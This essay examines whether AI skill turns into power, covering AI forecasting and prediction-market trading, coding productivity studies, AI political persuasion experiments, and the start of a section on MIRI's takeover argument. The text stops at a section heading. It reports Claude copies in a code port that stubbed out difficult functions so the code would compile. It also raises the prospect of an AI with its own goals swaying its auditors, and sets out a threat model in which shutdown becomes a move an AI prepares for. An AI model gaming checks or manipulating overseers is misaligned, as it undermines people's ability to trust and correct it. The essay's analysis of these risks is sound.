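ForecastBench's own models depend heavily on the market price. The benchmark scores forecasts on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 50. The models typically score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, still less than the 70.93 they would get by copying the price unchanged.

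The test is slightly stricter than it sounds because Dominus compared the entrants with the price on the day the forecasts were due, while the price in their instructions was ten days older and less accurate. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard score no better than copying the older price would.

Two entrants may have a real edge. Cassi's system beat the market's average Brier score by 0.022, and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017. Both results are significant without the correction, which it is reasonable to omit because other people had singled out these two entrants before Dominus ran the analysis. At prices near 50 cents, a Brier advantage of 0.022 would add about 0.044 to growth per bet, more than twice as much as the 10-point edge in the table above. But of the four platforms that supply the questions, only Polymarket uses real money, so nobody could have earned that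 return on the other three.

Tao and colleagues used questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, two exchanges where people trade for real money. They recorded search results every two days from 14 September 2026, while the events were still undecided, and gave the same records to several AI models. The models' final forecasts had Brier scores between 0.208 and 0.244, worse than the market's 0.176. On standard sports bets, the models were almost as accurate as the market price. They did much worse on questions about topics like album sales and awards, usually because they lacked information that some traders had.

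In one case, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales for an album. The market already put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99 percent, and the album sold 61,000. Sometimes the models had the facts but misread them. One contract required more than 225 ships to pass through the Panama Canal in a week, when limits on the canal allowed at most 226. Three models gave this a chance of 43 to 60 percent, compared with the market's 6 percent.

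Tao and colleagues then tested whether the models could profit from their disagreements with the market. The rule was to buy a dollar's worth of the side a model favoured whenever its forecast differed from the price by more than 5 percentage points. Every model lost money under this rule. One model that could see the prices and choose its own trades made no significant profit. These were general-purpose models with simple instructions, so the results are weak evidence about specialised systems such as Cassi's.

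The same experiment gives a reason to distrust profits from backtests, in which a system makes simulated trades on past events. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the events, with filters meant to exclude later pages, one search service still returned results that all but revealed the answer to 92 percent of the questions. A model using those results achieved a Brier score of 0.08, far better than the market's.

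### Trading with real money

Zhang and colleagues gave six leading AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January to March 2026. Each lost between 16 and 31 percent of its stake in 57 days. In the last month the models also traded on Polymarket, where they could choose from all the markets, and lost only 1.1 percent on average. Newer models have since replaced all six.

A model's win rate was a poor predictor of its profits. On Polymarket, a version of xAI's Grok won 71 percent of its settled bets and lost 1.85 percent of its money, while GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, won about 11 percent and nearly broke even. Contracts that cost 90 cents usually pay off, but one loss cancels the profit from nine wins.

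How a trader chooses and sizes bets can matter more than the forecasts. Wang and colleagues applied different trading rules to the same set of archived forecasts, which had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always saying 50 percent. Staking $10 on every contract that looked underpriced lost 10.7 percent. Staking more on the contracts with the largest apparent edge lost 55.5 percent, because the forecaster was often most wrong where it disagreed most with the market. A rule that discarded doubtful forecasts and then staked a quarter of the Kelly bet gained 15.9 percent, or $131, but it made only 42 trades, too few to show that the rule works.

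Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training a model to predict more accurately made its trading returns worse. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) simulated trading with Kalshi's historical data and found that agents that ignored fees could do badly because of trading costs and losing contracts.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a startup founder, whom Scott Alexander met at a conference, who claimed that the founder's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. That is a 57,000-fold gain, or an increase of 10.95 in log wealth. With a 60 percent chance of winning at even money, which adds 0.020 to log wealth per bet, this would take about 540 bets, or between two and three a day. With a 55 percent chance, it would take about 2,200 bets, or ten a day. Alexander writes that AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets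 a week, so either pace is feasible.

The size of the bets is harder to explain. A Kelly bettor with a 60 percent chance of winning stakes a fifth of their wealth each time, which would mean bets of $400,000 towards the end. In markets as thin as the one described earlier, where no contract can earn more than $940, the last stretch from $50,000 to $2 million would take more than 2,000 bets instead of about 180. The founder's system probably made many small bets at once, or found some much larger pricing errors.

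Luck alone is unlikely to explain any one person's success, because someone with no edge has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying their money that much, whatever their strategy. But if a million people tried, we would expect up to 17 to succeed by luck, and we would mostly hear about them. The case for skill is stronger because the company, Preseen, also came third in the spring Metaculus Cup and first in a Metaculus contest on financial questions. The only evidence for the profit, however, is the founder's word. The same is true of another company's claim to have beaten the stock market by 25 percent, which Alexander also relays.

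There is better evidence that some traders profit from less skilled ones. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) argues that most participants end up competing against professionals. It gives a rough idea of how much money there is to win from amateurs, but it doesn't show how much of the professionals' advantage comes from better forecasts rather than speed or lower costs, or how many professionals use AI.

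Another 57,000-fold gain would turn the founder's $2 million into $114 billion, more than 200 times what ordinary users had lost in Kalshi's whole history. Kalshi's trading volume was about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). But volume counts the same money each time it changes hands, and nearly half of it came from parlays, which combine several bets into one. When Alexander asked whether the AI could repeat its success over the next seven months, the founder said no, because it had already taken the easy money and people with similar AI systems were starting to compete for the rest.

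## From coding skill to finished work and income

A coding model's benchmark score leads to income only if the model finishes real tasks, somebody turns the finished tasks into a product, and customers pay for it. The money then goes to whoever is in a position to keep it. The effect of a large gain in skill can shrink at any of these steps.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the first step. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

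The tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

The same organisation, METR, began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results:

| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
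|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later results are consistent with zero effect, but METR thinks they probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so the keenest users of AI tended to stay away. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to count.

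A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a 12 percent speedup on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. The overall speedup rises to about 20 percent under assumptions that deliberately favour large gains among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. This correction is rough because nobody can measure the tasks that developers never submitted.

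### Why longer time horizons saved so little time

The longest time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, rose from about an hour in March 2025 to nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 late that year. Over roughly the same period, the returning developers went from being 19 percent slower with AI to 18 percent faster.

Part of the explanation is that a developer who hands a task to an AI system still has to write the instructions and check the result. If the system succeeds with probability p, and the developer does the task by hand whenever it fails, then:

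average time with AI = time to instruct and check + (1 − p) × time by hand

Suppose a task takes a developer an hour by hand, and instructing an AI system and checking its work takes 25 minutes. If the system succeeds half the time and the developer does the task by hand when it fails, the average time is 55 minutes, a saving of only 8 percent. If it succeeds less than 42 percent of the time, the developer would be quicker working alone.

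How long a task takes by hand also depends on who does it. METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people new to a project, while the developers in the trial knew their projects well. If an expert can do a task in 6 minutes that takes a newcomer an hour, as METR's engineers roughly could in their own codebase, then spending 25 minutes instructing an AI system and checking its work loses time even if the system never fails.

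Real tasks are also messier than the ones in METR's horizon tests, which have clear instructions and automatic marking. A mature project has conventions that nobody has written down, and its maintainers may reject code that passes every test. Becker and colleagues considered the projects' size and quality standards among 21 possible causes of the slowdown.

The keenest AI users were unwilling to take part, which mostly affected the second experiment. The gap between horizons and productivity in early 2025 was probably real, but the later gap is partly due to who took part and which tasks they chose.

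### Half a million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a far faster project, which moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner wanted to use Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash.

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on 3 of the 1,448 files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. None of the code worked at first, so the copies fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked through failing tests until the new version passed the tests on all six kinds of machine.

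Sumner rarely corrected code directly but often had to correct the process. Early on, some copies ran commands that interfered with the others' work. Later, copies told to get the code to compile did so by replacing difficult functions with empty ones.

The port took 11 days, and Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year. If that team had three members working 250 days each, output per working day rose nearly 70-fold. The nature of the task helps explain the contrast with METR's experiments. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and Bun's test suite, which makes a million checks, could show whether it did. An ordinary request for a new feature comes without an exact specification or existing tests for the result.

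Since June, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has run on the Rust port, which Willison (2026) found in his own installation. Sumner reports that the tool started 10 percent faster on Linux but otherwise "barely anyone noticed". That is a good result for a port, but it also means half a million lines of finished work changed little for users right away.

The port is valuable because it prevents crashes and repairs. It didn't save Anthropic a year of a team's wages, because the team had already ruled out spending a year on a rewrite.

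The port had no comparison group, and Sumner himself estimated the time saved. He also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model. Even if his estimate were several times too high, the gain would still be much larger than any METR measured.

### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so Anthropic has published figures about its own work.

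| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September 2026 | Who wrote the code | Who decided what to write, and whether it was useful |
| Engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024 | The volume of code per engineer | How good or necessary the code was |
| Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026 | Claude's share of the leading role | How much faster the work went |

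The first two come from Anthropic's stock-market filing, as quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The second compares average daily volume in the third quarter of 2026 with the average for all of 2024.

Even the share of code that AI writes depends on which code is counted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, earlier claimed that the share at his company was 90 percent. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share at the time at about 50 percent of the code merged into the company's software, though it was probably closer to 90 percent if single-use scripts were included.

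The 26 percent figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and is based on ratings by the company's own models. The figure, measured on a scale developed by Epoch AI, was 1 percent in March, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work but was not fully autonomous in any part of it.

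### Amdahl's law

A worker who does one part of a job faster still has to do the rest. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about computers that split work among several processors. If a fraction f of the job becomes s times as fast, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the job that speeds up | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 45 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
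|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 31 | 100 |

If coding takes up half of a researcher's working time, infinitely fast coding would only double the researcher's output. Coding ten times as fast would already raise output to about 1.8 times its original level.

Amdahl's law assumes that the parts of the job can't replace each other. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, relaxes this assumption in analyzing an earlier Anthropic figure, that contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In Kwa's simplest model, a researcher's output is the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the amount of other work. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The result can exceed 2 because extra code can replace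 some of the other work. For example, a researcher can try ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

Kwa also argues against a strict limit of 2. If other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers would move all the time they saved on coding to that work. They could then do twice as much of it and would need only twice as much code. But they merged eight times as much code. Either code can partly replace other work, or the researchers produced a lot of code they didn't need.

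Both may be true. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.8 times as many lines per task, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. With AI, people also write code that would not have been worth writing by hand, and Kwa has seen METR staff redo a project's entire statistical analysis just to check one result. Kwa's central estimate is that AI coding tools make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate of 4 in a March survey, but that may be too high, since developers in METR's trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

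The newer 45-fold figure is harder to interpret. At 8 times the code, Kwa's estimate stays between 2.7 and 2.9 across a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work. Kwa calls this a mathematical coincidence. At 45 times the code, the same equations and assumptions give anything from 3.7 to 12. The two figures also have different baselines and may count engineers differently, so the jump from 8 to 45 doesn't mean that productivity rose more than fivefold over the summer.

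Making researchers more productive speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. In a formula that Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress 1.8 times as fast if they have no extra computing power. To double the pace, they would have to be 3.5 times as productive. This roughly fits Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the report described research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The amount of code had meanwhile increased eightfold.

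### Whether AI is taking over the other half

The limit of 2 applies only if AI doesn't speed up the other half of the work. In Bun's case, copies of Claude also did most of the code review, which takes much of a programmer's day. In Kwa's model, making the rest of a researcher's work just 1.3 times as fast would raise the overall gain from 2.8 to 3.2.

Planning has been slower to change. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Users who knew more about the subject also got more work out of each instruction. The share of research that Claude leads rose from 1 to 26 percent in about five months, which suggests that this division of labour has since begun to shift.

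Choosing what to build may remain a bottleneck for longer. A reader of Kwa's analysis said they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. Some delays also have nothing to do with intelligence. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* includes examples from Anthropic, such as waiting to see what a drug does over decades of use, or waiting for an election's constitutional date.

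If AI takes over more of the job, the maximum speedup rises faster and faster, from twofold at 50 percent of the work to a hundredfold at 99 percent. The last few tasks that still need a person therefore matter most. For example, a company that automates everything except a weekly meeting can only go as fast as the meetings allow.

### When a small gain makes a large difference

Gains in skill can also have unexpectedly large effects when a job is worth nothing until all of it works. Suppose a program has 1,000 parts, an AI system gets ten attempts at each, and tests show which attempts have failed. If each attempt has a 40 percent chance of success, the system completes the program only about once in 400 tries. At 60 percent, it completes the program nine times in ten. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is optimistic because a model may repeat the same mistake on every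 attempt.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's newest models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although an earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. An average score can rise only modestly when a change like this happens. A large improvement can also leave a model just short of being useful, as may be the case in Hong's test of six models on Epoch's work, where none met the standard for an employee.

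Jobs across an economy have thresholds at many levels. A better model crosses only some of them, so total revenue can grow smoothly while individual jobs go from impossible to routine.

### From finished work to revenue

AI companies' revenue has grown roughly as fast as time horizons. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the combined revenue growth of leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. The time horizon has recently been growing about tenfold a year.

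The resemblance is weak evidence that longer horizons cause higher revenue. Any two quantities that grow exponentially will look related on a chart, and revenue also rises when companies find more customers or get more computing power to serve them. Quarterly revenue also doesn't follow the horizon closely. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 78 percent in a quarter, but Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 percent in the third, when it reached $17 billion, according to the research firm Sacra.

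Anthropic's study of coding sessions estimated the value of each task from what people offer freelancers for similar work, and found that the value of a typical task rose by about 25 percent. During the same months, the horizon more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 alone, so the value of a typical task grew much less than the length of the tasks people could delegate. Total value probably rose by more than 25 percent, because users may also have finished more tasks.

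### Who keeps the revenue

A model's price can be far below what its work is worth. Suppose a model saves a software company $100 of a programmer's time. If a rival offers an equally good model for $6, the first AI company can't charge much more than that, and the software company keeps about $94. If the software company's competitors use the same models, it will have to cut its prices too, and most of the saving will go to its customers. Todd expects competition, mainly from free models, to push prices below value. An AI company can keep more when its model is clearly the best and customers won't accept a slightly worse one, as in Rosen's superstar markets.

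AI companies also have to pay out much of their revenue. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites accounts that reporters obtained from OpenAI, with 2025 revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, though that included about $2 billion in charges for matching its staff's charitable donations. When coding becomes cheap, more of the money goes to suppliers of what is still scarce, including computing power.

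Claude wrote nearly all of Bun's new code but receives none of the income. Anthropic owned the program and the model and employed the engineer, so anything the port earns adds to Anthropic's resources.

A system that earns nothing can still direct resources if its owner lets it. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. According to a company blog post reported by KSL, Anthropic screens every action before an agent takes it, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. The agents could use a great deal of computing power, but only as long as the company allowed it.

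## From persuasive skill to political influence

Persuasion is the most direct route from skill to influence because it requires no product or market. But in politics, a change of opinion usually matters only if it lasts, affects a vote and changes the result, and much of the effect can disappear at each step.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers usually recruit people online and randomly split them into two groups. One group reads a political message or talks to a persuader, while the control group does neither or chats about something neutral. Everyone then rates their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed policy, from 0 to 100:

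persuasive effect = average agreement in the persuaded group − average agreement in the control group

The effect is measured in percentage points of agreement, which don't translate directly into votes. An effect of 5 points could mean that everyone moved from 40 to 45 and nobody changed sides, or that one person in 20 went from complete disagreement to complete agreement. Some researchers therefore also report the share of people who support the policy.

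### What makes AI more persuasive

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford, led two studies of how language models' persuasiveness grows with scale. The first, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 25,982 American adults on ten policy issues. Some had first read a short message written by a human researcher or by one of 24 language models.

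A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. On a logarithmic fit, making a model ten times larger added about 2.9 points. Training a larger model takes at least proportionally more computing power, so ten times the computing power would add no more than that. A curve that flattens at the top fitted the data better and predicts that the next tenfold increase in size would add less than one point. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers. Larger models may have done better mainly because they wrote coherent messages on the right topic, which the best models already did as well as the test could measure.

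In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. The table shows what else affected persuasion.

| Change | Gain in persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
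| Ten times the effective compute | 1.59 points | Higher, among models with the same later training |
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 points | 12.5 points lower |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.32 points | 2.2 points lower |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points | 62% instead of 78%, for the newer GPT-4o |
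| Training on earlier successful conversations (open models) | 0.26 points, not significant | 4.9 points higher |

The persuasive effect again grew logarithmically with computing power, by 1.59 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, raising the effect from 10 points to 20 would take about two million times as much computing power. Better training required much less. Picking the best reply raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o.

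The methods that made models more persuasive mostly worked by getting them to make more factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose, but falsehood itself didn't seem to help, since telling a model to invent facts made it no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model using every method at once would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in a typical conversation.

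A later study only partly confirms the value of facts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found no overall benefit from the same instructions in their first experiment. The instructions reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13. The chatbots persuaded people more than real campaign advertisements did, raising support for an immigration policy by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a video.

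### AI systems against human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against increasingly skilled people. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
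|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI systems' lead seems to come from writing faster and at greater length. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. An audience that slowed the exchange down might therefore remove most of the AI's advantage.

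### From stated opinion to lasting opinion and action

A month after the British conversations, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI systems' lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

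Getting people to act is a partly separate skill from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked AI models to persuade people to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Of eight strategies, arguing from facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A model's score on an opinion test is therefore a poor guide to how many people it can get to act.

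Signing a petition is also easy. In the comparison between AI and canvassers, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

### From opinion to votes

Chatbots shift people's views of candidates less than their views of policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues before the 2024 US presidential election. Conversations with a chatbot moved support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that remained a month later. Similar conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs had effects of more than 10 points.

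Effects in real campaigns are even smaller. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 49 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters. Their best estimate is that contact has zero average effect on whom people vote for in general elections. Contact many months before the election often changed people's stated choice, but the change faded before election day, and contact close to the election usually had no effect. Kalla and Broockman argue that by then voters have heard the arguments they care about, and most follow their party. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't use party labels to choose a side.

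These experiments predate AI chatbots. But nine of them tested doorstep conversations, which many people would expect to be the most persuasive kind of contact, and nearly all of those found no effect either. If a canvasser changes almost no votes in a general election, an AI system that is twice as persuasive may not change many.

Suppose, more generously, that persuasion does carry over to votes. A campaign in an election with a million voters reaches a tenth of them, or 100,000 people. A 5-point shift wins over 5,000, and half of them stay persuaded until election day:

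0.10 × 5 points × 0.5 = 0.25 points

The campaign gains 2,500 votes, or 0.25 percent of the total. If they all come from the other candidate, the margin changes by 0.5 percentage points, so the campaign can reverse a defeat only if it was losing by less than that. If only 14 percent of the effect lasts, as in the contest with human persuaders after 5 to 10 months, the margin changes by 0.07 points.

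Such close elections are uncommon, but a group that can choose among hundreds of races can concentrate on the closest. A few seats may then decide which party has a majority. Even so, the winners have to pass laws, and they may not want what the persuader wanted. Ballot measures avoid this step because the vote itself can settle the policy. Persuasion also seems to work best on ballot measures, so a persuader can probably change policy more per conversation there than in general elections.

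### Reach and cost

In the worked example, doubling the number of people reached has the same total effect as doubling the shift. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, points out that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A widely seen mediocre message will therefore usually have more influence overall than a brilliant one that few people see.

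AI makes the conversation cheap, but a campaign still has to get voters to take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, included the cost of recruiting voters in a simulation and estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary methods. Persuading the 5,000 people in the example would then cost $240,000 to $370,000 instead of $500,000. The saving could be larger now, since the chatbots in that study were only about as persuasive as advertisements. But Chen and colleagues thought ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. The participants in these experiments were paid to talk, often for 10 minutes or more, and few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long without pay. Campaigns still used AI text messages in the 2026 midterms,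 mostly to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

### Choosing whom to persuade

Campaigns can gain many more votes from the same number of conversations by choosing the right people to talk to. Kalla and Broockman's (2017) summary for campaigners describes how the canvassing group Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find voters who responded to its canvassers. In one state, concentrating on those voters gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations. For the 100,000 people in the example, that would be 5,600 votes, more than twice the original gain. The method found persuadable voters only in some elections, and it required large experiments that few campaigns can afford. AI could make the conversations in such experiments cheaper, but campaigns would still have to find out how people's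 views changed.

Tailoring the message to each person has helped much less. In the British conversations, giving the model information about the user added only 0.43 points. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had earlier found no significant difference between tailored and generic messages from GPT-4. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage from tailoring.

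### Trusted chatbots and rival campaigns

A chatbot that somebody talks to every day may be more persuasive than a stranger. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) argued that AI systems with personal connections to their users could make political advertising far more effective. The experiments described here can't test this, because the persuaders were strangers to the participants. The effects of repeated conversations might accumulate, or later conversations might add little.

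An everyday assistant also avoids the problem of reaching voters, because the voter starts the conversation. Millions of Americans asked chatbots about the 2026 midterms, and McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that the chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. A company could use these answers to favour one party without buying advertisements.

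If rival campaigns use equally good chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect should cancel out. Such cancelling doesn't explain the zero effect in Kalla and Broockman's field experiments, because the rival campaign didn't know which voters were in the control group and so couldn't respond only to those who had been contacted. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 study of human persuaders that AI companies could still tilt a contest between equally equipped campaigns by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

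Distrust has so far offered little protection against persuasion by chatbots. In one of the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that called itself an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. People also hardly noticed false claims. In the contest with human persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much people thought their partner had made things up. Outside a paid experiment, however, people who distrust a chatbot can stop replying.

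### Persuading one person with authority

Most of these losses come from trying to persuade a large audience. Someone who wants a planning permit needs to persuade only one official, and on a committee split five to four, changing one member's mind can reverse the decision. It also matters less that persuasion fades, because the official only has to stay persuaded until they sign the permit.

In the experiments, 48 percent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to different groups of human persuaders. But these were paid volunteers with nothing at stake. An official may have advisers, a legal duty and opponents who will argue back. An official can also ask for the case in writing and take a week to check it, which removes AI's advantage of speed. Knowing more about the issue seems to reduce AI's advantage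 a little, since its lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less.

Access is the other obstacle. A stranger's chatbot may never reach the official, but an AI system that already drafts the official's briefings has access every day. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern that an AI system with its own goals might try to sway the people who audit it. Auditors can't ignore the system as a voter can ignore a text message, because their job requires them to deal with it. But they can rely on tests and records that don't depend on what the system tells them.

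## Does a large skill advantage lead to control?

An AI system can influence a decision by persuading an official, but the official still controls the decision. Some AI researchers expect that systems with a large enough skill advantage would gain control of the world, no matter who tried to stop them.

### The argument in four premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the strongest case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. The part of the case about who would win a conflict needs four premises:

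1. AI systems will far exceed humans in the skills that matter for gaining power.
2. Humans who use AI tools will not close the gap.
3. The systems will be able to turn their advantage into resources and influence.
4. They will do so faster than humans can use their head start in resources and authority.

Whether AI systems would want control is a separate question. Someone can also find every premise likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each of the four premises has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41 percent. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. That requires an average confidence of at least 97 percent across the four premises.

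MIRI is so confident because it expects an enormous advantage, which would make all the later steps easier. At a minimum, it imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about 200 years of thinking each week. MIRI expects a war against them to go like a war between an eleventh-century army and a modern one.

Robert Miles's comparison to an amateur playing a grandmaster supports the same prediction, since the amateur can't expect to win. In Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), a podcast interview, Miles explained why chess and Go programs are nevertheless harmless. He would certainly lose to a Go program, but it can act only on the board. If a system can act in the wider world, switching it off or changing its goals becomes a move in the game, and the system can prepare for it.

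The chess comparison assumes that skill will decide the result, as it does when both players start with the same pieces. In handicap games, a weaker player can beat a stronger one by starting far enough ahead. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions they leave open, including whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

### Which skills AI systems will be far ahead in

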